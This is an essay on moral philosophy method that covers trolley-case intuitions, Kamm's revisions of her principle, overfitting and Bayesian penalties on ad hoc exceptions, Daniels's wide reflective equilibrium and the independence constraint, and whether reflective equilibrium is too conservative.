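Knowing about order effects may not be enough to avoid them. In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, Aaron Maltais asked what would happen if researchers told philosophers about the effect and let them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought the effect might shrink, but might also grow, because the warning could make people more anxious to be consistent with the answers they had already given.

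Individual philosophers can consider the cases in any order, but the profession as a whole has mostly read them in the order they were published. In a passage quoted in the same discussion, Michael Otsuka wondered whether philosophers accept turning the trolley onto a looping track only because Thomson introduced the loop alongside the original switch case. He had shown a group of undergraduates a footbridge case first, followed by a looping case of his own. Most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in either case. This was a show of hands in a lecture, which is weak evidence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had already taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which an author presented the cases and the view the author defended.

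## When adding exceptions to a principle goes wrong

Philosophers who write about the trolley problem often respond to a counterexample by keeping their judgment about the case and changing the principle. One such change may improve the principle, but after a dozen changes it may fit every case its author has considered and still be wrong about the next one.

### How a principle grows

Philippa Foot denied that the doctrine of double effect explains why one may turn the trolley. In her counterexample, a doctor can save five patients with a gas that will also kill a bystander who can't be moved. His death would be only a side effect, like the death on the side track, yet using the gas seems wrong. Foot instead proposed that the duty not to kill outweighs the duty to save, a view Thomson later adopted. On this view, a driver who will kill either five people or one may kill the one, but the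 doctor may not kill the bystander to save the patients.

In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) describes a case in which Foot's proposal permits too much. The driver can stop his trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man off a footbridge into its path. He too would kill one person instead of five, but Kamm judges that he may not press the button. She concludes that it matters how the person comes to be killed.

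Kamm's own proposal, the Principle of Permissible Harm, depends on the difference between causing people's safety and constituting it. When a bystander turns the trolley away from the five, nothing else threatens them, so its moving away constitutes their safety rather than causing it. Kamm calls their safety the "noncausal flip side" of the trolley's moving away. Roughly, we may kill one person if the death results from the greater good itself, or from something that has the greater good as its flip side. We may not do so if the death results directly from a mere means to the greater good, or if harming the person is itself such a means.

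| What happens | Kamm's judgment | Explanation under the principle |
|---|---|---|
| The trolley turns away from the five and hits one person | Permissible | The death results from the trolley's moving away |
| A turntable swings the five to safety, where their weight starts a rockfall that kills someone | Permissible | The death results from the five being safe |
| A bomb stops the trolley, and a fragment kills someone | Wrong | The death results directly from a mere means |
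| A button topples a man into the trolley's path | Wrong | Hitting the man is itself a means |

The looping track is harder to explain, because the five are saved only if the trolley hits the man on the loop. Kamm treats turning the trolley as permissible because, she argues, it removes the threat that the five originally faced. On her account, the trolley coming round the loop is a new threat, and hitting the man only protects a rescue that the bystander has already achieved. In a variant without the loop, a runaway tractor is also heading for the five and will stop only if the trolley is turned and hits the man. The tractor would have threatened them whatever the bystander did, so the principle forbids turning the trolley.

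Kamm then gives a counterexample to her own principle. Suppose that as the trolley turns, it presses a switch that stops the tractor, and the man on the side track dies without contributing to the rescue. She thinks the bystander may turn the trolley. But the trolley's moving away would not by itself make the five safe, since the tractor would still be coming, so the principle forbids turning it here too. She suggests fixing the principle by applying the strict requirement only when hitting the man is needed to produce the greater good.

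In another case Kamm considers, a trolley is heading for eight people, and a bystander can send it either into one person or into a life-support machine he owns, which is keeping five others alive. Kamm thinks he should send it into the machine, because the five have no right to his help. She therefore adds a further condition, that saving more people can justify a death only if failing to save them would give someone a complaint.

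She expects still more revisions. She tells her audience that the lecture may seem to contain many hypothetical cases, but "I assure you they will not be enough". Her 2007 book *Intricate Ethics* had already replaced an earlier version of the principle with a Doctrine of Productive Purity. In a review of the book, Brand-Ballard writes that one of the doctrine's two clauses covers harmful side effects "except possibly indirect side effects".

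### Three ways to answer a counterexample

The philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos studied this kind of revision in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a book written as a classroom discussion. The class is trying to prove Euler's formula, according to which the number of corners of a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. The formula holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but fails for a square picture frame with diagonal joints at its corners (16 − 32 + 16 = 0).

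One response is to redefine "polyhedron" so that the frame doesn't count, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Another is exception-barring, which keeps the formula but lists the solids it doesn't apply to, or restricts it to a class that looks safe. Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof, which removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. This works for a cube but not for the frame. Being stretchable in this way was a hidden condition of the proof. Adding that condition to the theorem, which Lakatos called lemma-incorporation, explains why the frame is different.

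A defender of double effect has similar options in the gas case. She can bar the case by insisting that anyone who releases a deadly gas beside a bystander must intend his death. She can add "except when the means is a gas". Or she can look for a condition that the switch case meets and the gas case doesn't, for example that the danger already existed and was only redirected. She can also deny that using the gas is wrong, whereas the students can't deny that the sum for the frame is 0.

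Finding a hidden condition is harder in ethics because there is usually no proof to check for a faulty step. Sometimes a reason for the principle can reveal the condition instead. Suppose you promise to meet a friend for lunch, and she tells you not to bother. You do nothing wrong by staying at home, so "always keep your promises" needs an exception. One reason for keeping promises is that they give the other person a claim on you, and since this claim belongs to your friend, she can give it up.

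### Testing an exception

This exception has support beyond the lunch case, because people can also waive other claims, such as debts. It explains why this promise differs from others. It also gives sensible answers in new cases. Your friend's brother can't release you from your promise to her, and a release she gives at gunpoint doesn't count. The exception "unless the promise is about lunch" would fit the original case just as well, but it has no other support and would excuse leaving a friend waiting in a restaurant.

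Kamm agrees that a principle should not only match our judgments but also reflect some morally significant value. She suggests that in permissible cases we substitute one person for others, while in wrongful cases we subordinate one person to others. Brand-Ballard thinks *Intricate Ethics* does little to develop such ideas. He also remarks that Kamm has yet to find an intuition of hers for which she can't formulate a principle. If some of her intuitions are mistaken, as most people's surely are, then she has formulated principles that fit mistaken intuitions too.

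Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, tests Kamm's distinctions on new cases. In one of her examples, a bystander has already turned a trolley from five people towards three, and can now turn it again towards one. Kamm thinks he may not do so if no single turn could have sent the trolley to that person at the start. Norcross points out that someone could tie the two levers together with string, so that one pull would send the trolley to the one person. Tying the levers would then seem to make it permissible to kill that person. Kamm could reply that the trolley still turns twice, but she would have to explain why the number of turns matters. Norcross, a consequentialist, reports that everyone he has asked, including many nonconsequentialists, thinks the second turn is permissible.

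He also compares Kamm's additions to the circles that Ptolemy's followers kept adding to their model of the planets. He asks why a trolley coming from a new direction is a new threat if one coming at a new speed isn't. If a new speed did create a new threat, we would be allowed to speed up the trolley so that it hits a large pedestrian crossing the track, whose body would stop it. This objection seems weaker, because speeding up the trolley never turns it away from the five, whereas sending it round the loop does, at least briefly. Kamm can therefore keep her distinction, but she still needs to explain why that brief safety should justify a death.

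### Overfitting

Suppose a scientist plots ten measurements that lie roughly along a straight line. Because measurements contain errors, the line misses most of the points slightly. A curve with enough bends can pass through all ten, but the bends reflect the errors, a problem statisticians call overfitting. The curve will therefore probably predict the next measurement less well than the line would.

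Forster and Sober's *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994) introduced philosophers to a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that helps with this problem. Akaike's method estimates how well a type of curve will predict new data by taking its fit to the existing data and subtracting a penalty for each adjustable number in its formula. A simpler or less ad hoc theory can therefore be expected to predict new data better even if it fits the existing data less closely.

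The comparison with ethics treats intuitions as measurements that contain errors. In *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*, Beckstead (2013) argues that we should judge a moral view by whole classes of judgments it gets right or wrong, and not dismiss it because of a few counterexamples. According to *A Summary of Nicholas Beckstead's Writing on Bayesian Ethics*, his reason is that the more biased we expect intuitions to be, the less a theory's fit with them should count in its favour.

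Powers's *Moral Overfitting* uses Kant to show how adding an exception can go wrong. Kant held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, but he also accepted that husbands were superior to wives. His principle makes no distinction between men and women, so it seems to condemn unequal marriages, which many of his contemporaries thought were acceptable. Adding the husband's superiority to the principle makes it fit their judgment, but the principle then also permits inequality in income and public life. (Powers is describing the resulting theory, not how Kant arrived at it.) Someone who refused to add the exception would have had a reason to question the judgment that unequal marriages were acceptable.

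Powers recommends giving priority to cases that a simple rule can generate, such as "someone can harm one person to save many", and doubts that Kamm's tractor cases qualify. This is close to monster-barring, because the tractor cases also involve harming one person to save many, and it isn't obvious why the rule should exclude them. Powers accepts that an exceptionless moral law would have to cover them, but thinks a simplified model for guiding action might not need to.

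### Twenty judgments and two exceptions

Probability can show how large this problem is. Suppose a person has made 20 moral judgments, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A simple principle contradicts two of them, so she adds an exception for each, and the patched version contradicts none.

If the simple principle is true, she has made two mistakes, and the probability of her making exactly these judgments is 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸. If the patched version is true, she has made none, and the probability is 0.9²⁰. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.9² ÷ 0.1² = 81, so on fit alone, her judgments favor the patched version by 81 to 1.

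But she chose the exceptions after finding out which judgments didn't fit. Suppose she could have added any of 50 clauses, all equally plausible beforehand. They form 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 possible pairs. Suppose also that she initially thought the principle was equally likely to have no exceptions or two. The 50 per cent for two exceptions is split evenly among the 1,225 pairs, so the simple principle starts out 1,225 times as probable as the pair she chose. The pair's better fit reduces that ratio by a factor of 81, which still leaves the simple principle ahead by about 15 to 1.

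The result depends heavily on how often her judgments are wrong:

| Chance that each judgment is wrong | Lead of the patched version on fit alone | Result after counting the possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9,801 to 1 | Patched version wins by 8 to 1 |
| 5 per cent | 361 to 1 | Simple principle wins by 3.4 to 1 |
| 10 per cent | 81 to 1 | Simple principle wins by 15 to 1 |
| 20 per cent | 16 to 1 | Simple principle wins by 77 to 1 |

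The two versions tie when one judgment in 36 is wrong, and it would be optimistic to assume such accuracy about complicated trolley cases. Norcross reports informally testing several classes with an example from Peter Unger, in which a trolley is heading for six people. Half of each class were given four options: letting it continue, turning it towards three people, blocking it with a second trolley carrying two people, or blocking it by steering a large man on motorised roller skates into its path. Between 75 and 85 per cent said that using the man was permissible. The other half were given only the first and last options, and in all but one class 65 to 75 per cent said that using him was wrong. Yet the students agreed that the extra options made no moral difference. If they were right, at least 40 per cent of the verdicts in those classes were wrong, whether or not using the man is permissible.

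The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. If a single bias, such as an aversion to physical contact, would have produced both misfits, they count as one mistake. The patched version's advantage in fit is then only 9 to 1, and the overall odds favor the simple principle by about 136 to 1. The figure of 50 clauses is harder to check, since nobody keeps a list of exceptions they would have been willing to make. With only 10 possible clauses there are 45 pairs, and if the mistakes are independent, the odds favor the patched version by 1.8 to 1.

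Akaike's method would be more lenient. If we treat each exception as one adjustable number, the penalty is 2, while the improvement in fit is the natural logarithm of 81, or about 4.4. But this penalty doesn't account for the search through 1,225 pairs, which would carry a penalty of about 7.1 on the same scale. *Model Selection* makes the general point that the danger of overfitting grows with the number of hypotheses one could have chosen.

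### If morality is complicated

In a passage that Norcross quotes, Kamm tells readers not to dismiss their judgments as errors just because a simple principle conflicts with them. They should assume that some other principle can account for all of these judgments, and "be prepared to be surprised" by what it is. Morality may be complicated, in which case a short principle is no more likely to be true than a long one. *Model Selection* argues that even science has no universal principle in favour of simplicity, and that appeals to simplicity rest on background facts about the subject. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties.

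But the example doesn't penalise complexity as such. Suppose the person was 90 per cent sure from the beginning that the principle had two exceptions. The simple principle would still be ahead of her chosen pair by about 1.7 to 1, because she had no more reason to expect those two exceptions than any of the other pairs. If she had singled out both in advance, for reasons that had nothing to do with these judgments, and thought the patched version as likely as the simple one, it would win by 81 to 1. She would also do better to find one condition that accounts for both misfits, as Lakatos's students did when they went back to the proof. If that condition came from a list of 50, it would beat the simple principle by 81 to 50. (Counting principles would miss all this, since the systematicity score in the formal model treats a principle with ten exceptions as one principle.)

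Statistical work on curve-fitting supports a similar distinction. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that balancing fit against simplicity works well only when we have a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each model. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober 2004) suggests that fitting a theory to known data is a mistake only if the method doesn't guard against overfitting. So someone who revises a principle to fit a case can be reasoning well, if she has some way of rejecting exceptions that have nothing in their favor except that they fit the case.

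The 15 to 1 result also doesn't show that the simple principle has no exceptions, because it compares that principle with only one pair of exceptions. Suppose that the other 48 clauses concern cases outside the original 20. If she adds up the results for every pair, the chance that the true principle has some pair of exceptions rises from 50 to about 63 per cent, while the chance that she has found the right pair rises from 0.04 to only 2.5 per cent. She can therefore reasonably suspect that the true principle has exceptions without believing her own version of it.

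## Wide reflective equilibrium and the work of background theories

An exception that fits a few awkward cases needs support from something other than those cases, and so does the principle it belongs to. Norman Daniels argued that some of this support should come from background theories, such as theories of what a person is, what morality is for and how societies work. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979), he described wide reflective equilibrium as coherence among one person's considered judgments, principles and background theories. Cunningham points out in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium* (2014) that a person can start with any of the three and move between them in any order.

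### What the wide form adds

Someone who wants only narrow equilibrium can stop once she has found principles that fit her judgments. Wide equilibrium also requires her to consider rival principles, including some that fit her judgments less well, and the arguments for and against each. These arguments may lead her to a new version of a principle, which she then has to test.

She can also use what Daniels calls a justificatory device, an imagined procedure for choosing principles. Rawls's original position is one. Another is the ideal observer, who knows all the facts and favours nobody, and whose approval is the test of a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such devices help people who feel surer about the conditions for choosing principles than about any particular principle.

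Background theories can weaken a case judgment, as Singer's evolutionary explanation of the footbridge intuition would, or a principle, even one that fits every judgment. Michael DePaul, whom Knight quotes, thinks it would be irrational to keep a moral theory that agrees with all one's moral beliefs after realizing that it conflicts with non-moral beliefs one finds more compelling.

Daniels also thought that narrow equilibrium answers the wrong question. In *On some methods of ethics and linguistics*, he takes up Rawls's comparison with grammar. A linguist may have done her main job once she has written a grammar that captures how someone speaks, but a philosopher who has captured how someone judges still has to choose between that moral outlook and its rivals.

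Rawls described the ideal of wide reflective equilibrium as considering every principle that might plausibly fit one's judgments, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments. He doubted that anyone could reach this ideal, so he settled for comparing his own theory with a few familiar ones.

### From judgments to the difference principle

Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible. Suppose a society consists of two groups of equal size and can choose between three economic systems. The numbers represent how well people's lives go:

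| System | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 22.5 |
| C | 12 | 60 | 36 |

The difference principle favours B, where the worse-off group does best. Strict equality favours A, and maximizing average well-being favours C.

One relevant considered judgment is that a child's prospects should not depend on the class or talents she is born with. If birth largely determines who ends up in which group, this judgment counts against C. But it doesn't single out B, and if anything it favours A. This judgment alone therefore gives no reason to adopt the difference principle.

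Rawls used the original position to narrow the choice. People behind the veil of ignorance don't know which group they will belong to, but both groups do better under B than under A, so they would reject A. Whether they would prefer B or C depends on how we describe their situation. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that each of them has an equal chance of being anyone, which favors C because it offers more on average. Rawls assumed that they don't know the probabilities. He argued that people choosing once, for their whole lives, should make the worst outcome as good as possible, which means choosing B.

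We therefore need a reason to prefer Rawls's description to Harsanyi's, and in Daniels's reconstruction the background theories provide it. One of them is a theory of the person. Rawls objected that utilitarians treat a society like a single person, who can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. Under C, one group bears the loss and another gets the gain. Someone who thinks, as Derek Parfit did, that the boundaries between persons are less deep than Rawls assumed has less reason to object to C. Daniels accepted that our view of personal identity can affect what we think of Rawls's device.

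Another background theory concerns the role of morality in society. Rawls thought that principles of justice should give citizens a public basis for settling their claims on one another, so the worse-off must be able to accept the system even after they learn their place in it. Whether they would accept it is partly a psychological question. Rawls expected people to find it hard to stay loyal to a system that gave them 12 when they could have had 15, merely because others gained more. If people turned out to accept such losses without resentment, the difference principle would lose some of its support, even though nobody had changed a moral judgment.

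### The independence constraint

A person must also justify her background theories. If she justifies them by the same judgments that her principles are meant to match, her reasoning is circular. Daniels therefore proposed what philosophers now call the independence constraint. The background theories must make the principles more acceptable than their rivals "on grounds to some degree independent" of how well the principles match the considered judgments. Otherwise, he thought, wide equilibrium gives the principles no more support than narrow equilibrium does.

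The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of someone who breaks the rule. She is convinced that no one should be very badly off, and this supports a principle of justice that requires society to keep everyone above some minimum. She then offers a second argument for the principle:

1. No one should be badly off except through their own genuine choice. (This is luck egalitarianism.)
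2. No one is responsible for their choices, so nobody is ever badly off through a genuine choice. (This follows from hard determinism.)
3. Therefore, no one should be very badly off.

The argument seems to draw on a theory of equality and a theory of free will, but her only reason for accepting hard determinism, the second premise, is her original judgment that no one should be very badly off. Without hard determinism, the first premise allows people to become very badly off through their own choices. The same judgment therefore supports the principle both directly and through the argument's second premise.

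Suppose this judgment favours her principle over a rival by 3 to 1. A background theory resting on separate evidence of the same strength would raise the odds to 9 to 1. Her theory leaves them at 3 to 1, even though it comes from a different branch of philosophy. If she had become a determinist because of what she had read about physics and the brain, the argument would have given her principle new support, which would have remained even if she had lost her conviction about poverty.

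Daniels argued that Rawls meets the constraint, because his theories of the person and of the role of morality do not merely redescribe the judgments behind his principles of justice. This is easier to accept for the psychological claims about loyalty and resentment than for the original position. In a passage that Cunningham reproduces, Rawls tells us to "work from both ends": when the original position yields principles that clash with our convictions, we may change it. Suppose a theorist stipulates that people in the original position don't know their talents, because otherwise they would choose a principle she finds unjust. If they now choose one she finds just, she can't count their choice as further evidence for it. To do that, she would need another reason for hiding their talents, one she could accept without knowing what they would choose.

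### Objections to the constraint

D. W. Haslett objected that the constraint encourages people to hold judgments back. A person could leave out some of her considered judgments while matching principles to judgments, then use them to support her background theories. She would meet the constraint only by artificially limiting what she considered at the start. Knight answers that this misunderstands the constraint. Any judgment that supports the principle directly counts as support for the principle, even if she tries to save it for later. Any support for her background theories has to come from elsewhere.

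Knight's answer deals with the trick but creates a problem when a judgment bears on both a moral principle and a background theory. The conviction that people are one another's equals supports equal political rights, and it also supports Rawls's theory of the person. On Knight's reading, we may use that conviction only once, so the theory of the person will look weaker than it is. That seems acceptable if the purpose is to see how much the theory adds to the case for equal rights, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to believe the theory.

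DePaul thought the constraint was unnecessary, because someone who deliberately invented background beliefs to suit her moral judgments would not be using reflective equilibrium. But most people who count a judgment twice probably don't notice. Daniels also worried that a principle might fit all of a person's judgments by accident. "Every coin in my pocket is silver" may be true, but it gives no reason to expect the next coin to be silver, whereas "copper conducts electricity" does give reason to expect the next piece of copper to conduct. Scientists recognise the second as a law partly because it fits with what they know about metals. Daniels wanted to use background theories to distinguish moral principles from accidental generalizations in the same way.

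DePaul replied that we could find out whether a principle fits our judgments only by accident by testing it against more cases. Margaret Holmgren suggested that it may be best to do both, which seems right because the two tests catch different mistakes. More cases will expose a principle that happened to fit the first dozen. They won't help much if a single prejudice has shaped all the judgments, since it will shape the new ones too. In a society that took the inferiority of women for granted, a principle that gave husbands authority over their wives could have passed any number of such tests. A theory about how girls' education affected their abilities might have raised a doubt, provided that its evidence didn't come from the same prejudice.

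*Defining the method of reflective equilibrium* (Schmidt 2024) treats the constraint as an optional part of the method. Daniels presumably reached the constraint by weighing the arguments for and against it, and he could not have assumed it while doing so. So there must be a more basic version of the method that lacks it. People using the basic version can still double-count without realizing it, which is a good reason to adopt the constraint once they have thought of it.

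### When the facts change

Facts also enter the process more directly, since applying a principle to a case requires beliefs about the case. Cordes (2024) points out in *The playing field of empirical facts* that even someone who wants only narrow equilibrium therefore relies on factual beliefs, and that the equilibrium may not last if those beliefs change.

His main example is the British rule against double jeopardy, which absolutely protected people from a second prosecution after an acquittal. By about 2000, several acquitted people had reportedly confessed. William Dunlop, who was acquitted in 1991 of murdering Julie Hogg, later admitted the killing to a prison nurse, among others. DNA testing added to the pressure on the rule. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, described a suspect whom a jury acquits because blood samples from the early 1980s prove nothing. Ten years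 later, scientists test the same samples and show with near certainty that he was at the scene.

The rule still barred the courts from trying him again, but many people now thought it unjust to protect him. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 resolved the conflict by allowing a second prosecution for serious offences when there is "new and compelling evidence".

Cordes contrasts this with a case in which the principle's verdict changes but the judgment does not. Peter van Inwagen holds that nobody could have free will if determinism were true, that moral responsibility requires free will, and that people are often morally responsible. If scientists proved determinism, his principles would imply that nobody is responsible for anything. Van Inwagen has written that he would then probably give up a principle he uses to show that free will and determinism conflict, because he is surer that people are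 responsible. Cordes expects such conflicts to be common because a principle treats a few features of a case as relevant, while an unprompted judgment can respond to anything a person learns about it.

Neither example shows that new facts determine which belief we should revise. In 2021, Germany passed a reform much like the British one after DNA evidence incriminated a man whom a court had acquitted of a murder in the early 1980s. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the reform in 2023. Constitutional judges interpret a legal text rather than seek reflective equilibrium, but a citizen could reach the same result by reflection. People already knew that courts sometimes acquit the guilty. DNA tests made it possible to prove this in more cases, so an absolute ban on retrying acquitted people would now protect more people who could be proven guilty. But the tests did not undermine the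 reasons for such a ban, such as sparing innocent people the fear of being tried again.

Cordes also thinks that moral beliefs can influence factual ones. When the evidence doesn't favour either of two factual claims, a person may have some reason to accept the one that makes her moral beliefs more consistent. As Brun and colleagues explain, this could lead someone to believe that determinism is false. Allowing this is risky, since people easily persuade themselves that the evidence is balanced when they want a particular answer. The independence constraint limits the harm, because someone who rejects determinism to suit her belief in responsibility can't then cite the falsity of determinism as further evidence that people are responsible.

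### Whether the wide method is empty

Wide reflective equilibrium might not rule out any moral view, because it allows any theory to count. Singer thinks we should disregard the intuition against pushing the stranger off the footbridge, and Kamm thinks we should look for a principle that explains it. Both can say they are seeking wide reflective equilibrium, since Singer will include his evolutionary theory among the background theories and Kamm will include her reasons for trusting intuitions about cases. The instruction to weigh everything relevant won't settle which of them is right.

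Joseph Raz concluded that the wide method leaves us with ordinary philosophical argument about which theories and ways of arguing are better, and "is then not a method in moral philosophy at all". Tristram McPherson makes a version of this complaint. He says that when a critic proposes a different way of doing ethics, defenders of the method treat the proposal as one more thing to consider instead of settling the dispute about method.

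Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek took this to its limit in a 2014 passage, which Schmidt quotes in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*. They considered a case in which the best arguments showed that virtually none of our existing moral judgments were credible, and that we should replace them with whatever follows from some theory. Wide reflective equilibrium would then lead to the same result as foundationalism, the view that some beliefs are justified without support from others and that the rest depend on them. There would be no alternative to the method, but only because it included all the alternatives.

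T. M. Scanlon grants that the charge is largely correct but denies that the method is vacuous, because it conflicts with two views about justification. The first is that we can pick out a class of judgments or principles in advance as justified on some other basis. The second is that we can leave a class of considered judgments out of the process altogether. R. M. Hare, for instance, tried to derive a method of moral reasoning from the logic of moral words, without relying on anyone's moral convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him with Richard Brandt and others as critics whose own methods are incompatible with reflective equilibrium.

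A critic can reply that Hare's arguments are philosophical arguments like any others, so if they are good enough, someone seeking wide equilibrium should accept them and then reason as Hare did. Schmidt's answer is that she may adopt a special method for ethics, but her reasons for adopting it and everything she derives from it remain open to revision. This rules out any philosopher who claims to start from a truth that nothing could overturn, as Descartes seems to have done.

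Schmidt's answer shows that the method excludes something, but not much, since he concedes that most philosophers today regard all their beliefs as fallible. Philosophers also dispute the older claim that the method excludes intuitionism, the view that we can know some moral truths directly. Daniels defended this claim, and DePaul set out to refute his argument in a dissertation, *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium*.

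Kenneth Walden accepts that little can be said about the method in positive terms. He sees it as what remains of our ordinary thinking when we stop assuming that we know in advance which evidence, procedures and standards of success are right. Schmidt objects that this would tell people only what not to do. His own definition also requires them to search widely and compare whole systems of belief. Someone who makes her beliefs fit a theory without questioning its doubtful assumptions has broken these rules, even if she regards all her beliefs as fallible.

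Rules like these can show that an argument is unfinished. As Rechnitzer points out, Thomson's argument still needed a background theory and a developed rival. But Schmidt's last rule is to choose the most plausible system as a whole, and Singer and Kamm will still disagree about which system that is. Raz is right that the method doesn't settle such disputes, so it is more useful for identifying what work remains than for testing the conclusion.

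This makes it important that defenders keep to one description of the method. Claus Beisbart and Georg Brun, whose paper Brun and colleagues summarise, point out that a vague method is easy to defend against objections one at a time. A defender can stress its strict rules when someone calls it empty, and its openness to every argument when someone calls it too restrictive. They argue that a single version can survive all the main objections. The formal model with its three scores is specific enough to avoid the charge of emptiness, since it determines the best theories and commitments once someone has fixed the weights. But it gains this specificity by leaving out most of what makes wide equilibrium wide. It contains no separate background theories, and its scores would not prevent a judgment from counting twice.

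## Whether the method only rearranges what one already believed

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium say that a person may revise any of her beliefs, but critics answer that she need not revise many. She can remove a few contradictions, find principles that fit what is left, and finish with much the same opinions as before. Critics also complain that the method gives bad results when a person's opinions are bad to begin with. This is a separate complaint, because someone whose moral beliefs are already sound loses nothing by keeping them all, and someone who gives up most of his beliefs can end up with worse ones.

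### How little a person has to change

In *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), Singer took Rawls's method to leave considered judgments fixed. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, replies that this is arguably a misunderstanding, because Rawls allowed people to revise them at any stage. Singer puts the objection more carefully in a 2005 article, where he says that a theory's acceptability depends to a significant extent on whether it agrees with the prior judgments we are unwilling to give up. That could be true even if every judgment were open to revision, since people may not want to revise them.

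Brandt complained that a person who holds moral beliefs with varying confidence and adjusts them until they cohere is only reshuffling her prejudices. He objected that she assesses each belief only by how well it fits with the others.

To explain why critics expect so little change, Freivogel describes a crude procedure that he calls streamlining:

1. If your beliefs are inconsistent, drop only as many as you need to make them consistent.
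2. Find a smallest set of the remaining beliefs from which all the others follow, and make these your principles.
3. Accept whatever follows from the principles.

The principles and judgments then agree perfectly, though the person has hardly changed her mind. Freivogel uses this procedure as a baseline that a good method ought to beat, and doesn't attribute it to any defender of reflective equilibrium.

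### A man raised to accept slavery

Suppose a man grows up among slaveholders. He believes that people may own slaves and that everyone should return runaways to their owners. He also believes that workers deserve their pay, that taking a child from its mother is cruel, and that enslaved people could not manage their own lives if freed.

If a defender of slavery has a belief about pay that conflicts with his support for slavery, he can restrict that belief to free workers, and he can restrict his belief about mothers in the same way. Consistency alone gives him no reason to give up his support for slavery instead.

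Someone who defends slavery might change his mind because of his other moral judgments. He may watch a neighbour sell a woman's young son and find that he can't believe it matters less because she is a slave. He might also be persuaded by a rival principle, such as that everyone is entitled to what they earn by their own work. Rawls's veil of ignorance might change his mind too, if he asks which laws he would choose without knowing whether he would be a slave or an owner. He might also learn new facts. If he reads the autobiography of Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, it will be harder for him to believe that enslaved people are incapable of running their own lives.

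He could resist each of these by calling Douglass an exception, blaming the neighbour and not the institution, and refusing to imagine himself as a slave. How much it should take to change his mind depends partly on how much weight his initial judgments deserve, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views on this.

Catherine Elgin gives initial judgments weak priority, meaning that a person should not give them up without a reason, though the reason may come from something the person did not believe at the start. Elgin worries that people can make their beliefs cohere by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. Her rule gives some protection to the man's acceptance of slavery, but it also protects his belief about mothers and children, so he can't disregard that belief just because it becomes inconvenient.

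Michael DePaul's radical version gives initial judgments no priority over later ones, which makes it easier to change one's mind, for better or worse. It allows for a moral conversion, in which someone adopts the outlook of a Marx or a Nietzsche and rejects much of what he used to believe. The slaveholder could hear an abolitionist speak and come to see his whole upbringing as a crime, even if few of his earlier beliefs supported that conclusion. But a gifted defender of slavery could just as well convert an abolitionist's son.

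Rawls called our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points" because we test principles against them for now but may still revise them. A slaveholder may hold as a fixed point that slavery is permissible. Rawls allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically, but he did not say that it must.

All three therefore let the man change his mind and differ mainly over whether slavery starts with a slight advantage. Whom he talks to may matter more. Rechnitzer and Schmidt complain that critics who want a stricter filter on initial judgments overlook the social side of the method. A planter who discusses slavery only with other planters will hear few of the objections he needs to consider, and none from the people he enslaves.

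### What a slight advantage does

The formal model, which scores account, systematicity and faithfulness, can show how much such an advantage matters. Suppose the man accepts ten claims. One is the principle that all people are entitled to what they earn by their own work. It implies seven of the others and contradicts the remaining two, that people may own slaves and that everyone should return runaways. He adopts the principle as his theory and must decide what to do about those two claims.

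If he keeps both, account falls by (2 ÷ 10)², or 0.04. If he reverses both, faithfulness falls by 0.04 instead. If he reverses only one, each score falls by 0.01. Multiplying these losses by the weights gives the total cost of each choice (systematicity has a weight of 0.55 throughout and doesn't change):

| Weight of account | Weight of faithfulness | Keep both | Reverse one | Reverse both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
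| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.0140 | 0.0045 | 0.0040 |
| 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.0090 | 0.0045 | 0.0090 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 | 0.0140 |

With the model's standard weights, in the top row, he gives up both claims. With equal weights he reverses one, so he might come to condemn slavery but still think people should return runaways. With the weights in the bottom row he keeps both, although they conflict with his own principle.

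The example favors the method because it gives him a principle that already counts against slavery. If the ten claims had instead included the principle that all people *except slaves* are entitled to what they earn, he could have adopted it and kept his views on slavery without penalty, since the model doesn't mark principles down for having exceptions.

### Freivogel's simulations

Christoph Baumberger and Georg Brun describe the same tension more generally. They say a person's position must be stable between a "conservative" pull from her initial commitments and a "progressive" pull from goals such as having a systematic theory. Whether the method is too conservative depends on how strong the progressive pull is.

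Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, a research poster, tested this with the formal model. He combined 225 patterns of implication among sentences with 25 sets of initial commitments and two sets of weights, which makes 11,250 simulations. He compared the results with streamlining and with an even cruder baseline, "simplistic adaptation", which keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. The results depended on the weights:

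| What he measured | Baseline | Less favourable weights | More favourable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the final commitments are from the initial ones | Streamlining | Model does worse | Model does better |
| Whether inconsistencies survive | Simplistic adaptation | Model does worse | Model does better |
| How simple the principles are | Streamlining | About the same | Model does better |

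Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative. He adds that weightings that work well tend to emphasize account and systematicity. He returned to the question in a journal article, *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?* (2024).

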